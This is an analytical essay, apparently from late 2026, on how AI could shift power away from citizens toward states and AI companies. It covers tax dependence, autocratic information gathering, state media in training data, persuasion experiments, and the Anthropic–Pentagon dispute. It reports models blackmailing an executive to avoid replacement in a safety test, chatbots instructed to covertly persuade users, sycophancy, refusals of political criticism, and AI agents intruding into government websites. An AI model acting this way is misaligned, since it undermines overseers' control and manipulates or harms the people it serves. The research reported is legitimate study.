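In this account, citizens can lose influence over the state without anyone planning a coup. Suppose a finance ministry collects more from AI companies each year and less from wages. Spending on power stations now brings in more revenue than spending on schools, so the ministry recommends power stations. The army automates because a rival has done so, and ministers ask AI systems to draft their bills because the drafts are good. Voters may approve of all this, since crime falls and public services improve. But protests and public consultations achieve less than they used to, and the government has less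 to lose by taking away a civil liberty. The paper calls this relative disempowerment. In the extreme version, which it calls absolute disempowerment, states pursue their own survival with no regard for people, who struggle to keep even basic freedoms.

The argument is convincing about incentives, but losing a reason to look after people does not give a government a reason to harm them. Politicians also still need votes as long as elections work. The paper responds that economic and political changes reinforce each other. Companies that profit from replacing workers can spend the profits on influencing policy and public opinion, which makes it easier to replace more of them. That could happen, but the paper's conclusion depends on how strong the effect would be, which it doesn't estimate.

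The argument that AI will free states from depending on their citizens assumes that governments will manage to tax AI. Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, expects this to be difficult. When people lose their jobs, income tax revenue falls just as demand for welfare rises, and the government has to "strike a deal" with AI companies to make up the difference. Those companies then gain a say in what the government funds. The problem would be worse outside the United States, because an American company could hold its intellectual property in a tax haven and charge its foreign subsidiaries for using it, leaving them with little profit to tax. Such a government would depend on a few large companies for money, unlike Kuwait, where the state owns the oil that funds it. Citizens lose influence in both cases, but in Carvalho's account the companies gain it and the ruler may not.

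*Position* (2026) proposes that governments raise money from AI use by taxing tokens, the small pieces of text that AI models read and write. It recommends passing this "token tax" now, while governments still have an incentive to care about their citizens. But the tax would also give the state an income that doesn't depend on anyone having a job, which is what makes oil money a problem. The tax would help citizens more if the law also entitled them to a share of the proceeds.

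### Democracy's competitive advantage

Democracies may have spread partly because they did better than their rivals. Von Knebel calls this their "evolutionary advantage" and says they did better in economic growth, in war and in handling information. One study he cites found that countries' GDP per head rose by about 20 per cent after they became democratic. Democracies have also won an unusually large share of their wars, with motivated soldiers and good military technology.

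He argues that AI could remove much of the advantage free societies have over unfree ones. If AI systems do most of the inventing, a free society may no longer invent more than an unfree one. A military that uses drones depends less on soldiers who believe in the cause, and autocracies may also have fewer scruples about using autonomous weapons. He thinks the advantage in handling information is the most likely to disappear, because AI could let a central government process far more information than Soviet planners could.

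He acknowledges that some of these advantages were already doubtful. Research is mixed on whether democracies are more innovative, and they may win wars mainly because they are choosier about which ones they start. Democracies could also compete on equal terms without being defeated. For them to die out through competition, autocracies would have to outperform them and either conquer them or persuade them to change.

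Von Knebel's stronger argument is about elites in democracies. If AI makes a country more unequal, the rich have more to lose from voters who want to redistribute wealth, and if the rich don't need workers, they gain less from keeping voters content. He thinks regimes that then provide decent services, as the Gulf states do, might be the most stable autocracies.

Carvalho takes this further, describing a tail risk (an unlikely but catastrophic outcome). Even a feudal lord, far above his peasants, needed a steward, a blacksmith and people to grow his food, and custom gave him duties towards them. An owner of capable robots would need none of them. Carvalho imagines a family that converts its car factory to make robots, which then grow the family's food and clean its house. Because nothing is bought or sold, the state has nothing to tax. He thinks such an elite would have no incentive to support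 schools, public healthcare or a universal basic income (a regular payment to everyone).

The self-sufficient household is the least plausible part of Carvalho's scenario. Its robots would need chips, metals and spare parts from thousands of suppliers, and a government could still tax its land. But the incentive could be lost even if households weren't self-sufficient, because the rich could keep trading with one another and still have no use for anyone else's work.

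### Votes, shares and pensions

People who lose their jobs keep the right to vote. A parliament can tax AI profits or data centres whether or not its voters work, just as Norway taxes oil companies' petroleum profits at 78 per cent. Unlike oil fields, however, software profits can move abroad. In January 2026, the countries behind the 15 per cent global minimum tax agreed to exempt American multinationals from much of it. Taxing AI should be easier for the United States, where many AI companies are based, than for Portugal.

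Voters' control over taxes also lasts only as long as elections do. Von Knebel cites a finding that once a democracy has started to become more autocratic, it avoids breakdown only about a fifth of the time. Strikes have been one way to stop that process, but they would no longer work well against a state that doesn't depend on its citizens' work. Voters would be wise to set up AI taxes and payments while they can still defend them by means other than voting.

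Wide ownership of AI companies could replace lost wages, but it wouldn't necessarily replace the leverage workers have because they can refuse to work. People with a share in a government-run fund usually can't withhold anything. Alaska has paid residents a yearly dividend from its oil fund since 1982. In 2016 the governor, Bill Walker, cut it by about half, and the state's supreme court upheld the cut. Walker gave up his campaign for re-election in 2018, and the winner had promised full dividends. Alaskans had a weak legal claim to the money, and what leverage they had came from their votes. People would have more power if they held shares in their own names and could vote or sell them, provided that courts stopped the government from seizing the shares.

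Pensions are the best evidence that democracies will support people who do not work. Italy spends roughly 15 per cent of its GDP on them. Pensioners vote in large numbers, so any politician who cuts their income faces a heavy political loss even if nobody strikes. But most workers also expect to grow old, which gives them a reason to pay for pensions, and they can go on strike to defend them, which pensioners can't. In 1995, strikes led by French rail workers forced the prime minister, Alain Juppé, to abandon part of his pension reform. A country in which almost nobody worked would have many more people to support and hardly any workers who could strike on their behalf.

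### Where American revenue comes from

In the fiscal year that ended in September 2025, the American government still got most of its revenue from people who work. More than four-fifths came from individual income and payroll taxes, and less than a tenth from corporate income tax. Individual income tax includes tax on investments, so the first figure somewhat overstates the share that comes from work. According to *Gradual Disempowerment*, labour's share of American GDP has been around 60 per cent for more than a century. A lasting fall in that share, together with a rise in taxes from AI companies, would be a better early sign of a rentier state than the unemployment rate, because people can keep their jobs for some time after a government has stopped needing them.

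## What rulers learn and what citizens are told

A state that no longer needed its citizens' work or taxes would still need to know what was going on among them. Dictators are often badly informed, because local people know things that never reach the capital and frightened people hide what they think. AI could reduce both problems. It also gives governments new ways to influence what their citizens believe.

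### Local knowledge and hidden opinions

In 1945 the economist Friedrich Hayek argued that no central planner could gather the knowledge an economy depends on. One person knows that a lorry is leaving half empty and another knows that a machine will soon break down, but this information is out of date by the time it reaches a ministry. Prices let people act on such knowledge without anyone having to collect it. If a tin mine closes, tin becomes more expensive, and factories use less of it even if their managers never hear about the mine.

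Officials may also lie in their reports to a ministry. After Mao Zedong launched the Great Leap Forward in 1958, Chinese officials reported enormous harvests because their superiors punished those who reported poor ones. The state took grain from the villages as if the figures were true, and tens of millions of people starved.

Ordinary people also express views in public that they don't hold. Timur Kuran, who studied why revolutions come as a surprise, calls this preference falsification. The political economist Ronald Wintrobe described the resulting "dictator's dilemma": the more people fear a ruler, the less he can tell who supports him, so repression may leave him less secure.

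The dictator's dilemma may be milder than it sounds. Gehlbach, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Is there really a dictator's dilemma*, point out that heavy repression hides the ruler's popularity from the opposition as well as from the ruler. The ruler would most like to have information that nobody else has. Farrell (2023), in *Fully automated data driven authoritarianism ain't what it's cracked up to be*, notes that this is why some authoritarian governments quietly run opinion polls that only officials may read.

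A ruler's bad information can also get worse over time. *Why Did Putin Invade Ukraine* models a dictator whose repression protects him for now but raises what he stands to lose later. He therefore picks subordinates for loyalty rather than competence, and makes more mistakes.

### What AI could tell a ruler

The historian Yuval Noah Harari argued in 2018 that twentieth-century dictatorships failed partly because they tried to bring all information to one place. He warned that AI could turn this weakness into a strength, because machine learning works better the more information it has in one place.

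The best argument that AI could help rulers learn the truth is that much of the information it would use doesn't depend on anyone's honesty. In 2007 Li Keqiang, who later became China's premier, told the American ambassador that he did not trust the GDP figures of the province he ran. He looked at electricity use, rail freight and bank loans instead. The economist Luis Martínez later compared countries' official growth figures with satellite records of light at night, and estimated that autocracies overstate their growth by as much as 35 per cent. AI could make checks like Li's routine in every district by comparing harvest reports with satellite images and lorry movements, and flagging officials whose numbers don't match.

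AI could infer people's opinions from their behaviour, such as what they read to the end. People may also tell a chatbot things they would hide from their neighbours. A government that could read those conversations would know more about private opinion than the Stasi did, at least until people realised it was reading them.

A ruler might also get better advice. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) reports that AI systems were already about as accurate as the best human forecasters on some geopolitical questions, and proposes giving leaders AI forecasts in a crisis. An AI adviser has no career to protect, and the ruler can check its track record.

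None of this would solve a Soviet planner's problem. Prices contain information because people spend their own money, so a planner who abolished markets wouldn't know what anybody would have paid, even with perfect records of deliveries. But modern autocrats don't need to abolish markets. China's government can leave most prices alone and use AI to watch officials, so Hayek's problem is a much smaller obstacle for it than it was for the Soviet government.

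### Learning from frightened people

Hidden opinions are harder for rulers to learn. In *Spirals of Delusion*, Farrell, Newman and Wallace (2022) answer warnings like Harari's by pointing out that AI trained on bad information gives bad answers, and that autocracies are worse at noticing. If hiring software in a democracy discriminates against a racial group, members of that group can protest or sue, and the people in charge find out. In a dictatorship, an error can reinforce itself. If software wrongly rates a district as disloyal, the police send more patrols there, the patrols make more arrests, and the arrests raise the district's disloyalty score.

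Farrell later described the essay's claims as plausible rather than proven. Eddie Yang has since tested one of them in *The Limits of AI for Authoritarian Control*, using 10 million posts from the Chinese social network Weibo and a model that a Chinese company used to score posts for political sensitivity. He found that AI becomes less accurate at censorship as repression increases, especially during political crises. Training it on more censored posts hardly helped, but adding posts by Chinese speakers on Twitter, where the censors had no power, helped significantly.

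More data of the same kind doesn't solve the problem. Suppose that 40 per cent of people oppose the government and one in ten of them admits it online, so that 4 per cent of users post criticism. A year later, opposition has risen to 60 per cent, but only one opponent in twenty still dares to post, so 3 per cent of users post criticism. By reading ten times as many posts, the ruler could measure that 3 per cent more precisely, but he would still conclude that he had become more popular, because he can't learn from posts how many opponents keep quiet.

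Foreign posts are only a partial substitute. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) notes that the coded language people use on Weibo or WeChat may look nothing like political talk on Twitter. However, Yang tested a censorship tool that predates current language models. These models are trained on vast amounts of uncensored text and can often infer what a new euphemism means from its context. His result is probably a better guide to how well AI can measure discontent than to how well it can delete posts that express it.

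People also change their behaviour once they know what the state measures. *The Limits of Authoritarian AI* (Anastasopoulos and Lian, 2026) cites Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. Its best example is the "health code" that controlled movement in China during the pandemic. After depositors at rural banks in Henan lost access to their money in 2022, local officials reportedly turned the depositors' codes red to stop them travelling to protest. Anyone in Beijing who relied on those codes would have seen a disease outbreak instead of a banking scandal.

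Anastasopoulos and Lian go further, arguing that better AI cannot solve the problem because any system must flag too many innocent people or miss too many opponents. A government does have to choose between these errors with any given system, but a better system makes fewer of both. They are right that a perfect police state is mathematically impossible, but a regime can survive with an imperfect one.

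The ruler's AI adviser may also flatter him. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because the updated model agreed with users too readily. In *sycophantic AI distorts belief, manufacturing certainty where there should be doubt*, Marcus reports a Princeton study in which flattering AI made people surer of themselves while keeping them from better ideas. A dictator's staff would have little reason to choose a model that contradicts him. Checking the adviser's forecasts would expose flattery about next month's grain prices, but revolutions are too rare for anyone to build a record of predicting them.

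AI will probably help a ruler most in tracking things that leave physical traces, such as harvests and freight, and least in predicting what people would do if they stopped being afraid.

### Obedience without loyalty

*Algorithmic A-Legality* makes the bolder claim that AI will leave authoritarian states less secure in the long run. The legal scholar Scott Veitch argues that these states rule by threatening people and by inspiring devotion to the nation or the party. Neither works on autonomous AI, which can't be jailed, can copy itself or move abroad, and can only simulate loyalty. A regime that relies on AI therefore gives government work to agents it cannot discipline, while automation leaves more citizens redundant and angry.

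A state that controls an AI system can retrain it, rewrite its instructions or switch it off, though Veitch is right that nobody can punish software. In May 2025 the chatbot Grok began to bring up a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa in conversations about baseball and sinus treatments, after someone at its developer, xAI, changed how it responded. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) mention this episode in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. In their own experiment, a written instruction was enough to make two commercial models quietly argue against their users' opinions for eight weeks.

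Simulated loyalty can also be enough for a regime that wants a chatbot to praise it, because the praise doesn't have to be sincere. The political scientist Solomon Messing compared how nine current models answer questions about China. DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model, gave the most favourable answers in both Chinese and English.

Veitch has better evidence that praise does not guarantee reliable obedience. In 2025 Anthropic tested 16 leading models from several companies in a fictional firm. In one scenario, a model with access to company email learned that an executive planned to replace it and that he was having an affair. In one version of this scenario, Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the executive in 96 per cent of runs. Instructions not to do such things made blackmail less common but did not stop it. The threat of replacement led to sabotage rather than obedience.

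Anthropic had designed the scenario to leave the models few other options, so the rate is weak evidence of how they behave in everyday use. It does support a narrower version of Veitch's claim, that a ruler can't be sure AI which obeys today will obey when the stakes change. He can't be sure of his generals either, but generals rarely all change their minds in the same way at once, and copies of one model might. AI is therefore a risk for a dictator, but whether he is worse off with it depends on how well his engineers can keep control of it, and Veitch assumes they will lose control.

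### How state media get into AI models

Governments can use AI both to learn what citizens think and to influence it. The most direct method is to regulate the models. Since 2023, Chinese rules have required public chatbots to uphold "core socialist values". A government can also influence foreign models that it doesn't regulate by putting large amounts of its own text online.

In *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) traced this influence in six studies. They first searched CulturaX, a public collection of web text for training language models, for long passages from some 700,000 Chinese news articles that the state had scripted or selected. About 3.1 million documents matched, which was 1.64 per cent of the Chinese part of the collection and roughly 41 times the number from Chinese Wikipedia. For some political leaders and institutions,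 the share reached 24 per cent. Only 12 per cent of the matching documents came from known government or news sites, so a company couldn't remove the material just by excluding those sites.

The researchers further trained a small open model, Llama 2 13B, on such text. After 6,400 scripted articles, the model's answers in Chinese were more favourable to the Chinese government than the original model's in almost 80 per cent of comparisons. Ordinary Chinese web text and unscripted news from state-controlled media also made its answers more favourable, but to a lesser degree.

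Nobody outside the companies can repeat that experiment on a commercial model, so Waight and colleagues compared answers to the same questions in Chinese and English. Nine research assistants, without knowing which was which, judged the answer to the question asked in Chinese more favourable to China's government 75 per cent of the time. On questions unrelated to China, they split about evenly. Across 37 other countries, models' answers in the local language were more favourable to governments where the press was less free. Messing repeated this comparison with current models and found a correlation of −0.89 between press freedom and pro-government answers, where −1 would be a perfect inverse relationship.

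These comparisons between languages can't rule out other causes, such as ordinary people writing more patriotically in Chinese. The training experiment makes state media a likely part of the explanation. It doesn't show that any government set out to influence the models, though governments now have a reason to try.

A model can also refuse to help a government's critics. Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews the company's content decisions, asked ten models for political criticism of leaders in ten countries. Osmonbekov (2026), in Fortune's *'Multi-part case study on China's media'*, reports that the models refused 34 per cent of requests about countries that restrict political speech and 14 per cent of requests about freer ones. The testers were in Australia, where such criticism is legal. Claude Sonnet 4 refused all five requests for a protest flyer about Xi Jinping but wrote all five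 about Donald Trump. Gemini 3 Flash and Grok 4 Fast refused none of the political requests, so developers can evidently avoid such refusals.

### How far chatbots change political opinions

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest experiments on AI persuasion. Almost 77,000 British adults each talked to one of 19 models about one of 707 political issues, for nine minutes on average, and rated their agreement with a position before and afterwards. Persuasive setups moved opinion by an average of 9.4 points on a 100-point scale. The paper estimates that the best combination of model, training and instructions would move opinion by 15.9 points, or by 26.5 among people who initially disagreed.

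The models persuaded people mainly with claims presented as facts. Telling a model to use information made it 27 per cent more persuasive than just telling it to persuade, while tailoring arguments to the individual added less than one point. In the most persuasive setups, nearly 30 per cent of claims were wrong, against 16 per cent on average. A small open model matched a version of GPT-4o when a second model selected its most persuasive replies, so dissidents and foreign agents could use the technique too, not only governments.

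People are harder to persuade about elections because they already have firm views. *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025) describes experiments around votes in the United States, Canada and Poland. In the experiment on the American presidential election, which had over 2,300 participants, six minutes with a chatbot arguing for one candidate moved the other candidate's supporters by up to almost four points out of 100, according to Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*.

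AI can also affect what people do. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) reports that a conversation with AI raised the share of people who signed a real petition by more than 10 percentage points. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) finds that frontier models are more persuasive in written conversations than skilled and experienced human persuaders.

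In nearly all this research, people were paid to have the political conversation. Velez and colleagues studied what happens when they aren't. They built a chatbot and had 3,160 American voters use it for ordinary tasks, for four weeks before the experiment and eight weeks during it. For one group, they instructed the chatbot to slip in arguments against the user's view of a universal basic income whenever the subject came up naturally. Another group used a normal chatbot and had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income at the end.

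| Experiment | Immediate effect | What remained |
|---|---|---|
| Hackenburg and colleagues: one conversation | 9.4 points out of 100 on average | 36–42 per cent after a month, for GPT-4o |
| Lin and colleagues: one conversation about an election | Up to almost 4 points among the other side's voters in the US | About a third after more than a month |
| Velez and colleagues: one open conversation | 0.36 standard deviations | Not measured |
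| Velez and colleagues: eight weeks of hidden persuasion | 0.034 standard deviations | Measured only at the end of the eight weeks |

In a hypothetical vote on a basic income of $1,500 a month, the open conversation would have shifted 21 per cent of votes and the hidden persuasion about 1 per cent, too little to distinguish from no effect. The chatbot had few opportunities to bring up basic income, mentioning it in only about 3.4 per cent of conversations. Four in ten users never saw it mentioned, even after the researchers added features to encourage talk about the economy.

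The comparison is a little unfair, since the researchers measured the open conversation's effect immediately, while some of the hidden arguments were weeks old. But fading alone doesn't explain the gap, because a passing remark in a chat about something else is less persuasive than a conversation about the subject. Even if only 40 per cent of the open conversation's effect had survived, it would still be 0.14 standard deviations, twice the estimated effect on people who received the hidden arguments.

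Users in the hidden group were also more likely to think the chatbot biased and less willing to keep using it. Velez and colleagues see this as a limit on companies, which would lose customers if they tried harder to persuade them. The risk of losing users would not restrain a government that blocks every other chatbot, or one that makes schoolchildren discuss politics with an approved model in lessons.

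### Rival sources

Persuasion by one side matters less if the other side can answer. In the American election experiment, chatbots moved voters in both directions, so two campaigns with equally good chatbots might largely cancel each other out. That is a guess, because each participant heard only one side. AI can also help people check what politicians tell them. *AI and democracy* (Page, 2026) describes an experiment with about 3,000 people. Those who used AI to research political questions got better at telling true claims from false ones. The gains were about as large as those from an ordinary internet search.

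People don't always look for rival sources when they can. In a study published in 2019, Yuyu Chen and David Yang gave Beijing university students free software to get around China's internet filter. The study covered about 1,800 students. Access alone had almost no effect, but students who were also encouraged for a few months to read foreign news kept reading it afterwards and became more critical of their government. A regime may therefore not need to convince people or block everything, as long as its own chatbot is the most convenient and few people look for another.

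Telling people that a chatbot is trying to persuade them makes it less persuasive. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) tested this disclosure on 60 British policy issues and found that it reduced persuasion on every one, by at least two points. A democracy could require the disclosure by law, though a government that wanted to manipulate its citizens would exempt itself.

Outside audits need less cooperation. Velez and colleagues point out that hidden persuasion has to appear in a chatbot's replies, so auditors can ask it the same questions every week and look for changes. They can also compare its answers in different languages without access to the training data, as Waight and colleagues did. Audits would miss instructions that apply only to certain users, unless some of those users shared their conversations. In a dictatorship, users would do so only if they trusted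 the auditor enough to overcome their fear of the police.

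## How governments gain control of AI companies

Private companies build most of the AI that a government might use to watch, police or persuade its citizens. A company can refuse to supply it, and in February 2026 the American developer Anthropic refused a demand from the US Department of Defense. Governments have several legal ways to overcome such a refusal. Some still allow the company to stop working with the government, while others give whoever runs the state control of the company's models.

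### Seven levers in American law

A government's weakest means of control is its own spending. A department can set conditions in a contract and buy elsewhere if the AI company refuses them, but the company then loses only a customer and keeps control of its product. The pressure grows if the department also forbids its other suppliers to use the product in their work for the department. A firm that builds aircraft for both the air force and airlines may then find it easier to drop the product altogether than to keep it out of its military work.

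A company that wants to do classified work also needs security clearances for its premises and staff. The Supreme Court held in 1988 that judges should rarely second-guess a refusal to grant one. The power to classify information is more limited, because officials can normally classify only what the government owns, produces or controls. The main exception is the design of nuclear weapons, which is secret under the Atomic Energy Act even if a private researcher works it out alone. If Congress extended that rule to AI, officials could decide which researchers could talk to each other.

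Export licensing gives the US government power even over companies that sell nothing to it. Under a 2018 law, the Commerce Department can require a licence to send chips, software or technical knowledge abroad, and showing controlled technology to a foreign employee in California can also count as an export. The government can use this power to bargain. In August 2025, Nvidia and AMD agreed to give it 15 per cent of their revenue from certain chip sales in China in return for licences, although the law forbids charging a fee for a licence application.

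Governments can issue orders that companies cannot legally refuse. The Defense Production Act of 1950, which Congress has to renew every few years, has let US presidents make companies accept defence contracts and put them ahead of other orders. President Biden used it in 2023 to make developers of the largest AI models report their training runs and safety tests. No court has settled whether the act could force a company to supply something it doesn't make, such as a model without its usual restrictions.

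Licensing would forbid a company from releasing a model until an official approved it. Drug makers already work under a similar rule, but no federal statute imposes one on AI developers.

The US government can also become a shareholder. In August 2025 it took about 10 per cent of the chipmaker Intel, mostly in exchange for grants it had already promised the company, but got no seat on the board. A "golden share" can give more control than a large ordinary holding. The government received one in US Steel in June 2025 as a condition of the company's sale to a Japanese rival. It lets the president veto a move of the headquarters and some plant closures.

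Nationalisation gives a government the most control over an AI company, but it is the hardest method to use. The US Constitution requires the government to pay owners fairly, and Anthropic was seeking a stock market valuation above $2 trillion in September 2026, according to Görgen (2026), in *The AI "owners" are in and out of control*. That is nearly two-fifths of the federal government's annual revenue. A president probably couldn't nationalise a company alone. Woodrow Wilson took over the railways in 1917 under a law that Congress had passed, but when Harry Truman seized the steel mills in 1952 without such a law, the Supreme Court made him give them back.

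A government could gain much the same control without buying AI companies, by setting up a single state project. Private contractors ran the Manhattan Project's main factories, but the government decided what they made and who knew about it. A similar project for AI would gather the best chips and researchers under one chain of command. It would also remove the rival developers whose AI systems might detect or resist a compromised system.

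This ranking is approximate. An official who can veto a company's next product may have more control over the company than a shareholder who owns a tenth of it.

### How China differs

China's government uses most of the same tools and some that the US government lacks. Since 2023, companies have had to pass a security assessment and register their algorithms before offering most chatbots to the public. A 2017 law requires organisations and citizens to support the state's intelligence work. The Communist Party has committees inside large private companies. In 2021, a state-backed fund bought 1 per cent of the main Chinese subsidiary of ByteDance, TikTok's parent company, gaining the right to appoint one of the subsidiary's three directors.

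The larger difference is what a company can do after it angers the government. In October 2020, Jack Ma, who controlled Ant Group, criticised China's financial regulators in a speech. Less than two weeks later, they stopped Ant's stock market listing, which would have been the largest in history, and Ma later gave up control of the company. Ant did not take the regulators to court, whereas Anthropic sued the US government in two courts and won in one.

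Control on this scale has economic costs. The wider crackdown on technology companies helped wipe more than $1 trillion off their market value. In February 2025, Xi Jinping invited Ma and other founders to a televised meeting where he encouraged private business. Xi can order a company to hand over its best model, but frightened founders may build worse ones, so he has a reason for restraint as long as he is competing with the United States.

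### Anthropic and the Department of Defense

Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) draws on the appeals court's opinion to summarise what happened next. The company had loosened its terms for national security work but still prohibited using Claude for "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans". In January 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, told his department to put "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. On 24 February he met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and gave him until the 27th to accept the wording. Anthropic refused on the 26th.

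The department said at the time that it had no interest in either use, and that mass surveillance of Americans was illegal. It objected to a supplier having the final say. Amodei replied in a public statement that current models were not reliable enough to run fully autonomous weapons. He added that the government can lawfully buy records of Americans' movements and browsing without a warrant, and that AI can assemble them into a picture of anyone's life. He also noted that officials had contradicted themselves by threatening both to label Claude a security risk and to compel its supply under the Defense Production Act because it was essential.

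Hegseth carried out the first threat on 3 March, when he formally determined that Claude's use in the department's systems "presents a significant supply chain risk". Anthropic received the notice by email the next day. On 6 March the department's chief information officer ordered Anthropic's products removed within 180 days. Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon's supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026) explains that the restrictions also cover defence contractors when they work for the Pentagon. Some contractors may go further than the restrictions require. In Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*, lawyers suggest that contractors consider whether to stop using the company's products entirely.

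The department had relied on two laws, so Anthropic challenged it in two courts. In August a federal judge in California found one designation to be "unlawful retaliation", according to Kelley (2026) in *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was 'illegal and baseless'*. On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. The law in the California case concerns sabotage by an "adversary", whereas the 2018 law in the Washington case covers sabotage or disruption by any person.

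The government argued that Anthropic might alter or disable Claude during an operation if it thought the military had crossed one of the company's limits. Anthropic answered that it has no access to models running on the military's classified systems. The majority in Washington held that the department had "ample support" for finding a security risk.

On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility or bad motive (quoted in Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026), and that Hegseth skipped the notice and the chance to respond that Congress required. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026), Morse expects the full court to agree, because it has reversed rulings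 in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. The petition was still pending when he wrote on 20 November, so Anthropic remained excluded from Pentagon work under one law despite its win under the other.

### Who should decide

The government has a good argument that suppliers shouldn't decide how the military uses their AI. Voters can remove a president but not Anthropic's board. Boeing doesn't choose which targets its bombers may hit, and if every supplier had its own list of forbidden operations, an army would be following rules that no elected person had written. Commanders also need to know before a battle that their software will work. Eastman (2026), in *Appeals Court Rules that Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a 'Supply Chain Risk'*, treats this need as central to the ruling that the Pentagon need not rely on a supplier whose restrictions could interfere with essential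 operations.

These are all reasons for the department to buy from another company, which it was able to do. Within hours of the deadline, OpenAI announced an agreement that allowed all lawful uses, though the company said it included similar limits. Anthropic's best argument is that the government also punished it for refusing. Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* reports Anthropic's warning that other American companies could face the same treatment if they refuse a Pentagon demand.

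The phrase "any lawful use" also gives the department wide discretion, because its own lawyers decide what is lawful, often in secret. The claim that elected governments should decide is most convincing when a legislature has made a decision. Congress has not settled whether the military may use AI to piece together the data it buys about Americans, and in February 2026 one department was deciding that by itself. The Senate never voted on the 2024 bill that would have restricted such purchases.

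Even if Anthropic wins, its limits will give the public little protection. The company wrote them, has loosened them once and could loosen them again. One company's refusal also achieves little if a rival is ready to take its place, just as Xu's refusal in 1989 did not keep the army out of Beijing.

### The commitment of 29 September

Seven months after refusing Hegseth's demand, Amodei signed an agreement with President Trump called the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). The other signatories were Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Elon Musk (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*).

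The companies undertook to do four things:

- maintain internal controls on their models
- assign a team to prevent unintended intrusions into other people's systems
- hire an independent auditor to check whether the controls work
- have a committee of the board review the auditors' reports

All of this is voluntary. Trump called it "morally binding", and the text says only that it "may make sense to codify these steps" later. Görgen objects that no public authority receives the reports or can penalise anyone. He also notes that shortly beforehand, in late September, OpenAI confirmed that its agents had got into websites of the Commerce Department and the federal stock market regulator earlier in the year. Outside researchers found the intrusions, which the company hadn't noticed.

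Görgen is right about the lack of enforcement, but the arrangement also gives the president some informal power. The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) reports that Trump plans a ten-person board to oversee AI safety. Nobody has defined the board's powers. According to Hashim, Irwin and Ford's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), a White House body called the SI Force had by early December given developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors. They also describe approval before release as, in effect, the administration's current approach, although no statute provides for it. A company that missed the auditing deadline might not break any law, but it would annoy the officials who decide on its contracts and export licences.

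### Three bills in Congress

Hashim and his co-authors compare three proposals, none of which had become law by 4 December 2026. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, require evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones.

| Proposal | Who tests the models | Main powers and limits |
|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act, a draft by Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy | Government evaluators inside the companies, before internal or external use | The commerce secretary can block a release; the regulator can limit how fast capabilities grow; developers are liable for unintended actions against third parties |
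| MONITOR Act, by Adam Schiff | Independent organisations | A licence: no release of an advanced model without approval |
| FRONTIER Act, as revised by Lori Trahan | Independent organisations | The government can block dangerous models, but there are no binding federal safety standards |

Hashim and colleagues consider the SAFE AI Act the strongest bill, but they see its timetable as its biggest problem. The commerce secretary could almost immediately issue emergency halting orders, the bill's most discretionary power, while most of the other measures, including the detailed standards, would take 18 months to start.

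None of the bills would override stronger state laws. The original FRONTIER Act, from July, aimed for uniform national standards to avoid a patchwork of state rules, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Differing state rules are inconvenient for companies, but they mean that a president who goes easy on a friendly developer cannot stop California from acting against it.

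Companies are trying to shape these laws too. Anthropic circulated its own draft bill, which leaked in October. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, argues that the draft is much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and might make it legally harder than it is now to stop the release of a dangerous model.

### What a power to block gives the executive

The case for letting governments block dangerous models is strong. If a model could help someone make a biological weapon, nobody can recall it once its files are public, and a fine afterwards would not undo the release. But an official who can block a dangerous model can also delay a safe one, and the company may give up a great deal to avoid the delay.

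Suppose a company has a $200 million defence contract that forbids the use of its AI for domestic surveillance, and expects a new model to earn $1 billion a month. It would lose at most $200 million if the government cancelled the contract, but $3 billion, and perhaps its lead over its competitors, if the regulator delayed the model by three months. An official could delay the model by asking for another round of tests, without mentioning surveillance, and leave the company to guess what would speed up the release.

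American law forbids some of this. In *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024), the Supreme Court unanimously held that officials may not use their power over regulated companies to punish or suppress someone's speech. But the NRA could allege specific threats by a New York regulator, and an unexplained delay in approving a model leaves much less evidence. The president can also fire the commerce secretary, so a secretary who approved a critic's model might be dismissed.

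Congress could make the power harder to misuse. It could require the regulator to publish its tests in advance, decide within a fixed time and give written reasons that a court can review. If the regulator missed the deadline, the case could go to a judge, because automatic approval would be dangerous if the model were unsafe. Independent testers, as in the MONITOR and FRONTIER bills, would produce results that no political appointee had written. Government evaluators might learn more about the model, but they would answer to the same administration as the official who makes the decision. Congress could also keep anyone who buys AI for the government out of the approval process.

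A block on release can also strengthen the company. If the law stops the company from selling a model but not from using it, it ends up with a powerful system that nobody else has. The SAFE AI Act deals with this by requiring tests before internal use as well.

### Could a company outgrow its government?

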